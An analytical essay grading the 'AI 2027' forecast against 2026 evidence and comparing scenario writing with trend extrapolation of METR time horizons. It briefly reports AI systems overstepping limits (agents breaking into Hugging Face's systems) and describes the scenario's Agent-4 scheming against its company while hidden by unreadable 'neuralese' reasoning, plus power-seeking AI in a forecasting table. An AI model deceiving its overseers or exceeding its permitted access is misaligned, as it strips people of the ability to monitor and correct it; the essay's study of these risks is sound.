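In the scenario, the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion. OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, or 56% of the predicted value, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters. That price is already old, since Anthropic was selling shares to the public by November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The scenario's figures imply that investors would value the leading company at about 45 times its annual revenue. OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 was about 25 times the revenue it reached that year. At that multiple,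 a company would need $100 billion in annual revenue to be worth $2.5 trillion.

In a third prediction, a central path from the team's 2025 model has the 80% time horizon for coding reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a measured value of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. He also reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models can now handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's own capability index instead of measuring it directly.

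Getting from 35 hours to 120 takes about 1.8 doublings. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) estimated that the horizon doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, AI would reach 120 hours around the middle of 2027. That would be about 27 months after the scenario was published, compared with the 21 months it forecast, so progress would be 0.78 times as fast as the scenario predicted, close to the August figure.

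That comparison uses benchmark tasks, which have clear instructions and a definite right answer. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do at their own researchers' work, and the results are far lower. Naam uses these results to calculate 80% time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. He concludes that *AI 2027* overestimated real ability by more than 100 times. He appears to use a version of the graph that contained the error, but the 120 hours on the corrected path is still 450 times as long as 16 minutes.

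The forecast was about METR's kind of task, and Naam credits the authors with warning that everyday work might be harder. So the prediction may come true on the benchmark about six months late but still describe everyday work very poorly. Closing a 100-fold gap takes nearly seven doublings, or about 27 months at four months each. Naam doubts that it will close so fast, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

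### From 75% of the pace to five months ahead

The remaining prediction for the end of 2026 is that AI will make the leading company's research on AI software go 1.9 times as fast. This was the authors' weakest item for 2025, but new evidence in November 2026 made the prediction look too cautious.

The evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

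This 1.9 does not measure the same thing as the scenario's. The scenario's figure covers only software research, which counts for half of all progress, so it implies that overall progress would be 1.45 times as fast as without AI. METR's figure already covers overall progress, but includes causes other than AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, which leaves

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

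On this reading, AI was already speeding up progress more in the autumn than the scenario projected by the end of the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also estimated 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a figure by November below 4%.

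Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it, would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors then changed their forecasts sharply, and all of them expected one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry."

Their conclusion depends heavily on a number that outsiders cannot check. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration between 1.3 and 3. If it were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the extra progress, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24,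 and the world would still be behind the scenario. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of the "intelligence explosion" who thought the report was "missing too much".

Other explanations are possible. Naam argues that Anthropic grew quickly partly because it was catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR's statement about training compute rules out one kind of input, but a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

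The November post measures only one item, so the August grades for revenue, valuation, China and public opinion still stand. But it exposes a weakness in the pace multiplier. The team was still projecting dates from an average pace of 75% when, if METR is right, AI had already begun to accelerate progress. If METR is wrong, the team has abandoned a broad set of measurements for one uncertain estimate. In either case, the forecast changed too much in three months to be treated as precise.

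### How strong is the track record?

Almost all the grades for *AI 2027* come from its authors, who chose which sentences counted as predictions, how to weight them, and which version of a faulty graph to use. They also published their spreadsheets, reported embarrassing results, and preferred the lower of two averages for 2025. They probably didn't inflate the grades deliberately, but they may still have been tempted to read their own vague sentences generously.

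It is also easy to be misled by which scenarios people remember. Suppose 50 people had written detailed scenarios in 2021, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo through luck. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

and that person would now be famous for foresight. With only five writers, the chance falls to 23%. Since very few people wrote anything comparable, luck is a less convincing explanation than it would be for a successful stock-picker. But the shortage of rivals also leaves the 54% score with nothing to measure it against. The 2025 grading offers a comparison with Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness against Kokotajlo's 1.43. Its author calls this somewhat unfair, because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. A better test would apply one set of rules to all the vignettes from the 2021 workshop.

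Forecasts that do not tell a story provide a rough benchmark for those that do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the leaders of AI companies slightly faster. Todd suggests that what the company leaders expected in six months typically took between six and 18, a pace multiplier between 1 and 0.33. *AI 2027* falls within that range, with progress at 65–90% of its predicted pace, and did comparatively well. But AI advanced so quickly in this period that any optimistic forecast would have looked good, whatever method produced it.

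Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) offers a comparison, because it reached similar conclusions mainly by extending trends. A scorecard from mid-2026, whose author relied on an AI model for much of the research, rated eight of its predictions. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were still open and two were too early to judge. The predictions on track concerned models' abilities, progress in computing power and algorithms, and investment, which had exceeded the essay's projections. Aschenbrenner wrongly expected freely available models to fade as American companies guarded their methods, but by mid-2026 the best of these models were only three to six months behind. This was a mistake about what competitors would do, as were *AI 2027*'s predictions of a Chinese mobilisation and of OpenBrain's lead.

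## What does a single path fail to see, and what helps?

A scenario writer who follows one path chooses one answer at every step and then continues as if the alternatives were impossible. This saves a lot of work, but it can mislead the writer even when every choice looks sensible at the time.

### The likeliest next step can start an unlikely history

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a country's parliament will pass no AI law this year. If it passes none, she thinks a strict law, a weak law, and no law are equally likely next year. If it does pass one this year, she thinks there is a 90% chance that it will leave the law unchanged next year and a 10% chance that it will amend it.

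| This year | Next year | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| No law (60%) | Strict law | 20% |
| No law (60%) | Weak law | 20% |
| No law (60%) | Still no law | 20% |
| A law (40%) | No change | 36% |
| A law (40%) | Amendment | 4% |

Someone working step by step would write "no law" for this year, because 60% is more than 40%. Their two-year history then has a probability of 20%, whatever they write for next year. The most likely history, at 36%, begins with the less likely first step. Choosing the more likely first step can also mislead them about whether a law will be in force by the end of next year. One is in force by then in 80% of these futures, but a writer who chose "no law" and then "still no law" would be describing the other 20%.

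The ranking depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities. If she merged the strict and weak laws into "a law passes next year", the history that starts with no law would have a probability of 40% and rank first. So two histories can be compared only at the same level of detail. Kokotajlo compared *What 2026 looks like* only with equally detailed alternatives. But he wrote it one year at a time, and choosing the most likely development for each year does not always produce the most likely trajectory.

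A writer can reduce the problem by sketching the next two steps for every serious option before choosing one. Redrafting from the beginning, as the *AI 2027* team did, also helps, because by the second draft the writers know where each early choice leads. But they also know the ending, and may start arranging earlier events to reach it. Kokotajlo had worked forwards to avoid doing this.

### One number in place of a range

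Now suppose that a new technique has a 30% chance of making a company's research ten times as fast and a 70% chance of making no difference. The most likely speed is 1, meaning no change. The mean is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7

A writer who assumes in every later step that research continues at its old speed ignores the tenfold speed-up, which happens in almost a third of possible futures. Using the mean speed-up of 3.7 is no better, because research does not go 3.7 times as fast in any possible future. Work that would have taken ten years at the old speed will take either ten years or one, which averages 7.3 years, but a forecast based on the mean speed-up would give 2.7 years.

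Averages also hide whether a threshold is crossed. If regulators would step in only when research became more than five times as fast, there is a 30% chance that they will, but a forecast that assumes a speedup factor of 1 or 3.7 would leave this out.

The 2027 chapters of *AI 2027* project forward from a single value in a very wide range. The team's margin of five times faster or slower means that AI could take anything from about ten weeks to five years to overtake humans at every task. The political steps in the story fit only the middle of that range, because Congress could hardly organise a hearing in ten weeks and five years would include at least two national elections.

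A single path also leaves out qualitative alternatives. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain lets its AI reason in long lists of numbers, called "neuralese", instead of written English. The change makes the AI more capable, but people can no longer read its thoughts, which is one reason Agent-4 can plot against the company for a while without anybody being sure of it. AI 2027 concedes in an expandable box that the first AI systems to automate AI research may still think mostly in honest English. Researchers would then notice bad intentions much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Readers who skip the box will not learn of this alternative, and those who open it still cannot tell how likely it is, because the box gives no probability.

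### An early mistake and everything built on it

One wrong entry in the state can make later forecasts wrong, even if they are reasonable in themselves. The damage depends on how many later forecasts rely on that entry.

Kokotajlo's story of the divided internet shows how such a mistake can affect every later step of a forecast. He told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to him openly left-wing and used their moderation decisions to influence public debate. He extended the trend and supposed that within five years they would be using AI to do this more effectively. People who disliked the result would leave and build their own spaces, and by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives would be using separate internets.

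Each step follows plausibly from the previous one, but the trend the scenario started from reversed. Kokotajlo now thinks this kind of moderation became unfashionable. Some companies became more neutral and others backed Donald Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter instead of building a rival to it, and many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo said he would have claimed a success if the split between X (formerly Twitter) and its competitor Bluesky had gone further. Astral Codex Ten also counts the scenario's wave of AI propaganda as an error, because it didn't happen.

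So the forecast failed at least partly because of a guess about company politics that had little to do with AI. Collier suspected other causes. She said that people rarely change their core political beliefs, and that developers have found it hard to make models depart from the views that dominate their training data. Kokotajlo replied that a company trying to sway its users would do it too subtly for outsiders to notice, and he remains very unsure how much AI propaganda exists. Repairing the forecast requires knowing which explanation is right, because a change in the political mood could revive the storyline if companies merely lost interest, but not if the persuasion doesn't work.

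The 2021 scenario also predicted a correct outcome but was wrong about how it would come about. Kokotajlo expected that by 2025 AI agents would use computers, browse the web and work by themselves for long periods, and they did. He thought developers would achieve this by training language models on games, especially Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. Developers used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. An AI called Cicero did learn to play Diplomacy well, but in 2022, and Kokotajlo recalled that its human opponents had not known they were playing against a machine.

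Predicting the wrong route damaged only the forecasts that depended on it. Kokotajlo predicted that the assistants of 2026 would be good at video games, partly because he assumed that developers could simply add more games to the training. That forecast failed. He also predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, get confusing results and argue about them. Collier thought this had happened often in 2025. This forecast required capable agents, regardless of how developers trained them. The route probably also affected who felt the consequences first, since agents that learn from coding problems reach programmers before anyone else.

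Most later steps in *AI 2027* rely on OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals. The team imagined a lead of three to nine months, but in early 2026 it estimated the real lead at zero to two months. In the story, the lead lets OpenBrain keep Agent-2 to itself in January 2027 without losing its customers. By July its rivals are only approaching OpenBrain's January level, so they ask for regulation but are ignored. In August the White House considers seizing the rivals' data centres and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. When a committee debates in October whether to stop using Agent-4, the only competitor it worries about is Chinese.

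Each of these events would look different with an American rival a month behind. OpenBrain could hardly withhold its best model for half a year. The government would have several companies to supervise, and a pause at one might let another take the lead. One reader of the AI Futures Project's first grading suspected that customers were already getting the best coding agents about a month after the companies had them, whereas the story had led that reader to expect at least four months. The same reader doubted that anyone was in the lead, because different companies were ahead in different areas. If so, the story was wrong partly because it described the race with a single number.

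### Did AI 2027 leave room for the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

No company in *AI 2027* does anything like this in 2026. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, partly because of the danger, but keeps training it. In June it stops launching giant new training runs, but only because it has better uses for its computing power. In August officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. In September the safety team makes the first proposal to halt work on safety grounds, asking to put Agent-4 "on ice". The company follows that advice only in the slowdown ending.

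The team had therefore considered pauses, but as a late and desperate response to an AI that might be plotting against its makers. *AI 2027* points out that the executives and officials who decide would lose much of their own power by slowing down. The real companies paused earlier, for a shorter time and while their rivals were close behind. The story also lacks the event that would have prompted such pauses. Its entry for late 2025 says AI in everyday use no longer causes incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and nothing in its 2026 entries resembles the attack on Hugging Face.

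This is a small mistake about dates, since a few weeks barely change a timetable that runs over years. It matters more as evidence about how companies behave after a scare, because the story's two endings depend on that. But the evidence is limited, since a company's willingness to give up two weeks of some of its training doesn't show that it would give up its lead.

### Anchoring on one scenario

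Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number someone else supplied and adjust it too little. A detailed scenario supplies dozens of such numbers, along with characters and a plot. A reader who thinks 2027 is too early may move the whole story to 2030 and feel sceptical, but still picture one dominant company, a theft by China and an AI that thinks in neuralese.

The pace multiplier has a similar weakness, because it keeps the scenario's sequence of events and only stretches the dates. In the original scenario, progress from automated coding to superintelligence takes place within 2027. At the 65% pace that the AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026, it runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At the time, Kokotajlo expected automated coding in 2029 and superintelligence only about a year later. A multiplier can't produce that forecast from the original scenario, because it can't delay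 the start without slowing the later progress by the same proportion.

A forecaster can guard against anchoring with little effort by writing down their own predictions of who will lead, by how much and when before reading anyone else's scenario. Anchoring is harder to avoid after reading a famous scenario.

### Writing several branches

The most direct remedy is to follow more than one answer. In the AI law example, a writer who follows both first steps, each with one of its most likely continuations, covers 20% + 36% = 56% of the possible histories instead of 20%. For the uncertain research technique, the writer can keep one branch with the tenfold speed-up and one without, labeled 30% and 70%.

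The work of exploring branches grows quickly, however. Two options at each of ten steps make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete paths. Simulation models can run that many, but only for things that can be expressed as numbers. A tabletop exercise can explore an extra branch in a day, but only roughly. Someone writing full scenarios has to choose a few points at which to branch.

A branch can only account for mistakes made after the point where it splits off. The two endings of *AI 2027* split in October 2027, so both contain the same exaggerated lead. Late branches take little work to write because they share most of their text, but they leave the early steps untested. An early branch needs an almost entirely new story. The AI Futures Project had to go back to the beginning of 2026 to write its scenario of a closer race.

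Forecasters can't branch at every entry, so the best ones to branch on are uncertain entries that many later steps depend on. OpenBrain's lead is one example. The date of a protest in Washington is just as uncertain, but little else depends on it.

### Building contrasting scenarios from critical uncertainties

Scenario planners avoid relying on one starting story by listing critical uncertainties, which are very important factors that nobody can predict with confidence, and combining their possible outcomes. The main British example is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five futures for officials to test their policies against.

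The office built its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five critical uncertainties: AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Staff compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office added job loss as a sixth uncertainty, because the old version had mixed up how widely people use AI with its effect on employment.

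The method makes it harder for one forecast to determine all the others. In two of the five scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", adoption is wide, many people lose their jobs and security measures work less well. Someone who correctly predicted slow progress would still have to prepare for both.

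Five scenarios cannot cover every combination of conditions, though. Only "Take-Off" has runaway progress, and it also has countries competing and developers neglecting safety. No scenario helps an official plan for very fast progress while governments cooperate. The office also left out any action by the British government so that departments could test their own policies against each future. That suits its purpose, but a step-by-step forecaster would have to work out the British response as well as the others.

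CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, used a similar method on a larger scale. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered to decision-makers and did not simply cause or follow from one another. It defined each as a yes-or-no question. "Automated AI R&D", for example, meant that AI could make the entire research process at least three times as fast. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It then wrote each story year by year and had 20 experts from outside the industry criticise the drafts. The process took eight months.

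A single rule can remove a large part of such a set. CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not care enough about AI until it was speeding up its own development. Excluding that pair of answers, out of nine in each combination, eliminates 2⁷ = 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. In *AI 2027*, however, China starts racing when AI makes OpenBrain's work on algorithms only 1.5 times as fast. Whichever view is right, a reader of the finished scenarios would not see that CFG had considered the question.

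CFG also dropped futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so to keep the set small and because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for planning, but anyone who treats the published set as a representative sample of possible futures will overestimate the danger.

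Neither organisation gives probabilities, so officials can see whether a policy would fail in "Take-Off", but not how much money to spend on preventing that. Contrasting scenarios are also not always independent of the famous single ones. CFG took early ideas from Kokotajlo's 2021 post, used the computing forecasts of *AI 2027* to help set its upper limits, and had Kokotajlo and Lifland among its 20 experts. If their estimates of computing power are wrong, several of CFG's scenarios may be wrong in the same direction.

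The experts did catch one assumption that CFG had carried too far. Its first draft ended the arms race in open conflict, but the experts argued that the two powers might settle into a long, wary stand-off, so the team wrote both endings.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree gives a probability to each of several possible answers. McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, studied whether these trees help people find better questions to forecast. They interviewed 21 specialists, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Every interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the study defined as a population below 5,000. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, and that would change this estimate considerably. The researchers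 offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions and turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then around 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if the event happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each answer could be expected to remove.

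One superforecaster's estimates show how this works. The question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of voting, banking, housing or the internet. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and extinction a 0.1% chance, rising to 10% if the event happened. Without the event, the chance of extinction must then be

(0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5% ≈ 0.05%

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is zero if the forecaster is certain and largest at p = 50%. Before the forecaster learns the answer, the entropy is H(0.1%) ≈ 0.0114. Afterwards it is on average

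0.005 × H(10%) + 0.995 × H(0.05%) ≈ 0.0085

which is about 25% lower. An event with a 1-in-200 chance can therefore be well worth asking about, because half of this forecaster's fear of extinction runs through it.

The table shows the superforecasters' average answers for six events.

| Event | Chance that it happens | Effect on the estimate of extinction | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
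| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds badly, by 2050 | 6% | × 23 | 6.3% |
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life, by 2030 | 16% | × 13 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | × 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | × 2.4 | 1.6% |
| Experts consider extinction-level germs possible and soon affordable, by 2030 | 39% | × 1.9 | 1.4% |
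| An AI arms race with no dominant country or company, by 2030 | 39% | × 1.0 | 0.3% |

For events up to 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

With only eight forecasters, one answer can dominate an average. The forecaster in the example accounts for most of the 3.6% in the second row, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The researchers could not show that any single question was better than any other. Their quick first round, in which colleagues stood in for the specialists, was also a poor filter. A question the researchers picked at random from the bottom half of that round's ranking later came second among the specialists' questions for 2030.

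The last row of the table is relevant to OpenBrain's lead. The superforecasters thought that an arms race without a dominant power would leave the risk of extinction unchanged, and the specialists thought it would raise the risk by only a tenth. By their estimates, an error about OpenBrain's lead would change the plot of *AI 2027* much more than the chance of disaster. Only a dozen people answered the question, and it combined a race between countries with one between companies, so this is weak evidence at most. But it shows how a scenario writer could use a tree to decide which doubtful entries are worth a branch.

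Seven of the superforecasters then judged combinations of four events from the table: the mass deaths, the exclusion from ordinary life, the power-seeking AI and the affordable germs. Each forecaster divided 100% among the 16 possible combinations of these events happening or not. On average, they put the chance of extinction at 0.94%. Their estimate was about ten times as high if all four events happened, and less than a third as high if none did. A single path would have covered only one of the 16 combinations.

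The exercise may also have changed some minds. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction since the previous summer, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers could not tell whether the increases came from thinking through the combinations or from the news of the intervening months.

The main drawback is the labour involved. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and its organisers advise others to write only one or two questions per interview. Larger trees soon become unmanageable. A tree also leaves out much of what a scenario contains. It shows that one event makes another more likely, but not necessarily why, or what companies and voters do in between. The scores measure how much people *expect* to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the questions for 2030 have answers.

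### Starting again from the present

A forecaster can also discard the old steps at regular intervals and start again from what has actually happened. On the ten-step path with a 90% chance of getting each step right, the chance of getting every remaining step right is 35% at the start. It rises to 48% once three steps have passed and the forecaster has corrected the state to match what happened.

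In 2026, the Government Office for Science rewrote all the evidence behind its scenarios because AI had changed so much since 2023. It kept nearly all of its critical uncertainties, however, because they still described what people did not know. The office had not published the first set of scenarios until April 2025, so readers had little more than a year with them before the replacement arrived.

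CFG needed to make changes within eight months, before it had published. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggested that the American lead might shrink, so CFG gave one of its scenarios a new ending that involved more countries and developers. The new ending came too late for the formal round of expert criticism.

A forecaster who rewrites often can seem nearly right all the time without ever having made an accurate long-range forecast, because the newest version always starts close to the present. The remedy is to keep the old versions and continue grading them, as the AI Futures Project does with its 2025 predictions.

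Starting over also corrects only the mistakes that people can already see. By January 2026 it was clear that several American companies were close together, so the team could build that into a new story. It had no comparable evidence about the pauses of the following summer. If later evidence shows that events are following the story at a different speed, new dates may be enough. If it shows that the state is wrong, as it was with OpenBrain's lead, the writer has to go back to the first step that used that state.

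## How does the method compare with trend extrapolation?

For a forecaster who only wants to know what AI systems will be able to do, trend extrapolation is the main alternative to writing a scenario. AI forecasters most often extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI systems more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure how long the tasks take humans, it pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be five. An AI agent attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it can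 do.

AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the length of the task and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is 1/2. METR fits H and b to each system's successes and failures. If H is 12 hours and b is 1, the system completes 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore three hours.

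A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may be much more likely to succeed at some of them than at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What a doubling time means

METR plots each system's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon has doubled at a roughly constant rate. If it doubles every d months, then

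horizon after m months = horizon now × 2^(m/d)

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the best horizon a year later would be

12 × 2^(12/4) = 96 hours

and with a doubling time of seven months it would be

12 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 39 hours

The first is nearly two and a half working weeks and the second is about one. Both rates have some support. The trend from 2019 to 2025 is close to seven months, while estimates for recent models are closer to four.

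The two forecasts diverge quickly, and after three years they are 6,144 hours and about 424 hours, a ratio of more than 14. They differ less about dates. If a year's work is a project that takes a person 2,000 hours, the faster trend reaches it in the summer of 2028 and the slower one in mid-2030. That two-year difference should concern a forecaster more than the ratio, because it is what matters to somebody making plans.

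Trend extrapolation also requires choosing the shape of the curve. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

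The estimated doubling time also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks in January, its estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. A 12-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 56 hours at the old rate and 83 at the new one.

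### Where the measurements run out

To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to tell how much more the model could do. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR.

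That interval affects the forecast more than the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time. If the doubling time is four months, a starting value of 5.3 hours grows to 42 hours after a year, and a starting value of 66 hours grows to 528. The two ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months of progress at that rate.

METR (2026) explained in March that a curve-fitting mistake had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, and that fixing it lowered recent results by up to 20%. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

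Such problems could affect the slope of the trend line or only its height. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for people who failed a task and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a consistent error in the human completion times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At a four-month doubling time, that error would shift every projected date by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

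Witkin objects to the whole exercise in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's human times come from a very small, biased sample, and that its tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them, they involve no other people or AI agents, and mistakes have minor consequences. METR acknowledges the limits of its tasks. Its human times are also for people new to a project, such as a freelancer in the first week, so an eight-hour horizon does not correspond to a day's work by an experienced employee.

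On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on work that matters for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Adding longer tasks extends the chart, but it doesn't settle how far success on checkable work will carry over to work that is harder to check.

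### What each method gives the forecaster

Extrapolation produces a number, and a forecaster can put a range around it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra set her median at 24 because progress seemed to have sped up, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about half her median, and she judged that her forecast had been much too conservative.

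She took seven weeks to reach that judgement, and anybody could follow her reasoning. Grading the 2021 scenario involved two people's opinions, an AI model and a disagreement over the word "substantially". Scenario writers can make their forecasts easier to check by including more numbers, as *AI 2027* does, but many of the most important predictions, such as whether a government becomes alarmed, have no agreed measure.

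Extrapolation leaves a lot out. A forecaster can't tell from a 96-hour horizon who owns the system, what it costs to run, whether anybody loses a job, or even how the system will do at ordinary work. In its study of other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

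Figures from inside a company give some idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish its own research tasks without help:

| Human time required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, months after METR's benchmark had put the 50% horizon at 12 hours. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

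Judging by the same figures, performance on real work may be rising about as fast as performance on the benchmark. In October, the agents' success rate fell by about 11 percentage points each time the length of a task doubled. Between March and October, their success rate in each group rose by 22 or 23 points, which is equivalent to doubling the length of task they could complete at a given success rate twice in seven months, or once every three and a half months. This calculation is rough, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Naam found much slower growth from June to October when he looked at the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. So two people can extrapolate different trends from the same company's records because they chose different success rates.

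People can also agree on the trend line and disagree about what it implies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Erdil has argued that advanced AI is decades away, mainly because he thinks benchmark scores are a poor guide to how close it is. More points on METR's chart will not resolve that disagreement. To make progress, the two would have to predict what a system with a given score will change in a company, which is the kind of question forecasters write scenarios to answer.

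### Iterated and direct forecasts

Economists have studied a similar choice for decades. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict unemployment twelve months from now. She can estimate how each month's figure depends on the previous month's, predict next month's figure, use that to predict the month after, and continue until she reaches the twelfth month. Economists call this an iterated forecast. Alternatively, she can make a direct forecast by estimating how each month's figure relates to the figure a year later and predicting in one step.

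Applying a monthly rule repeatedly compounds any error in it. Suppose unemployment is above its usual level, and 90% of the excess remains after each month. After a year, 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of it remains. A forecaster who wrongly estimates the monthly figure at 95% will predict that 0.95¹² ≈ 54% remains. A direct forecast, which projects the whole year in one step, avoids this compounding. But its estimate is noisier, because forty years of data contain 480 monthly changes and only 40 separate yearly ones.

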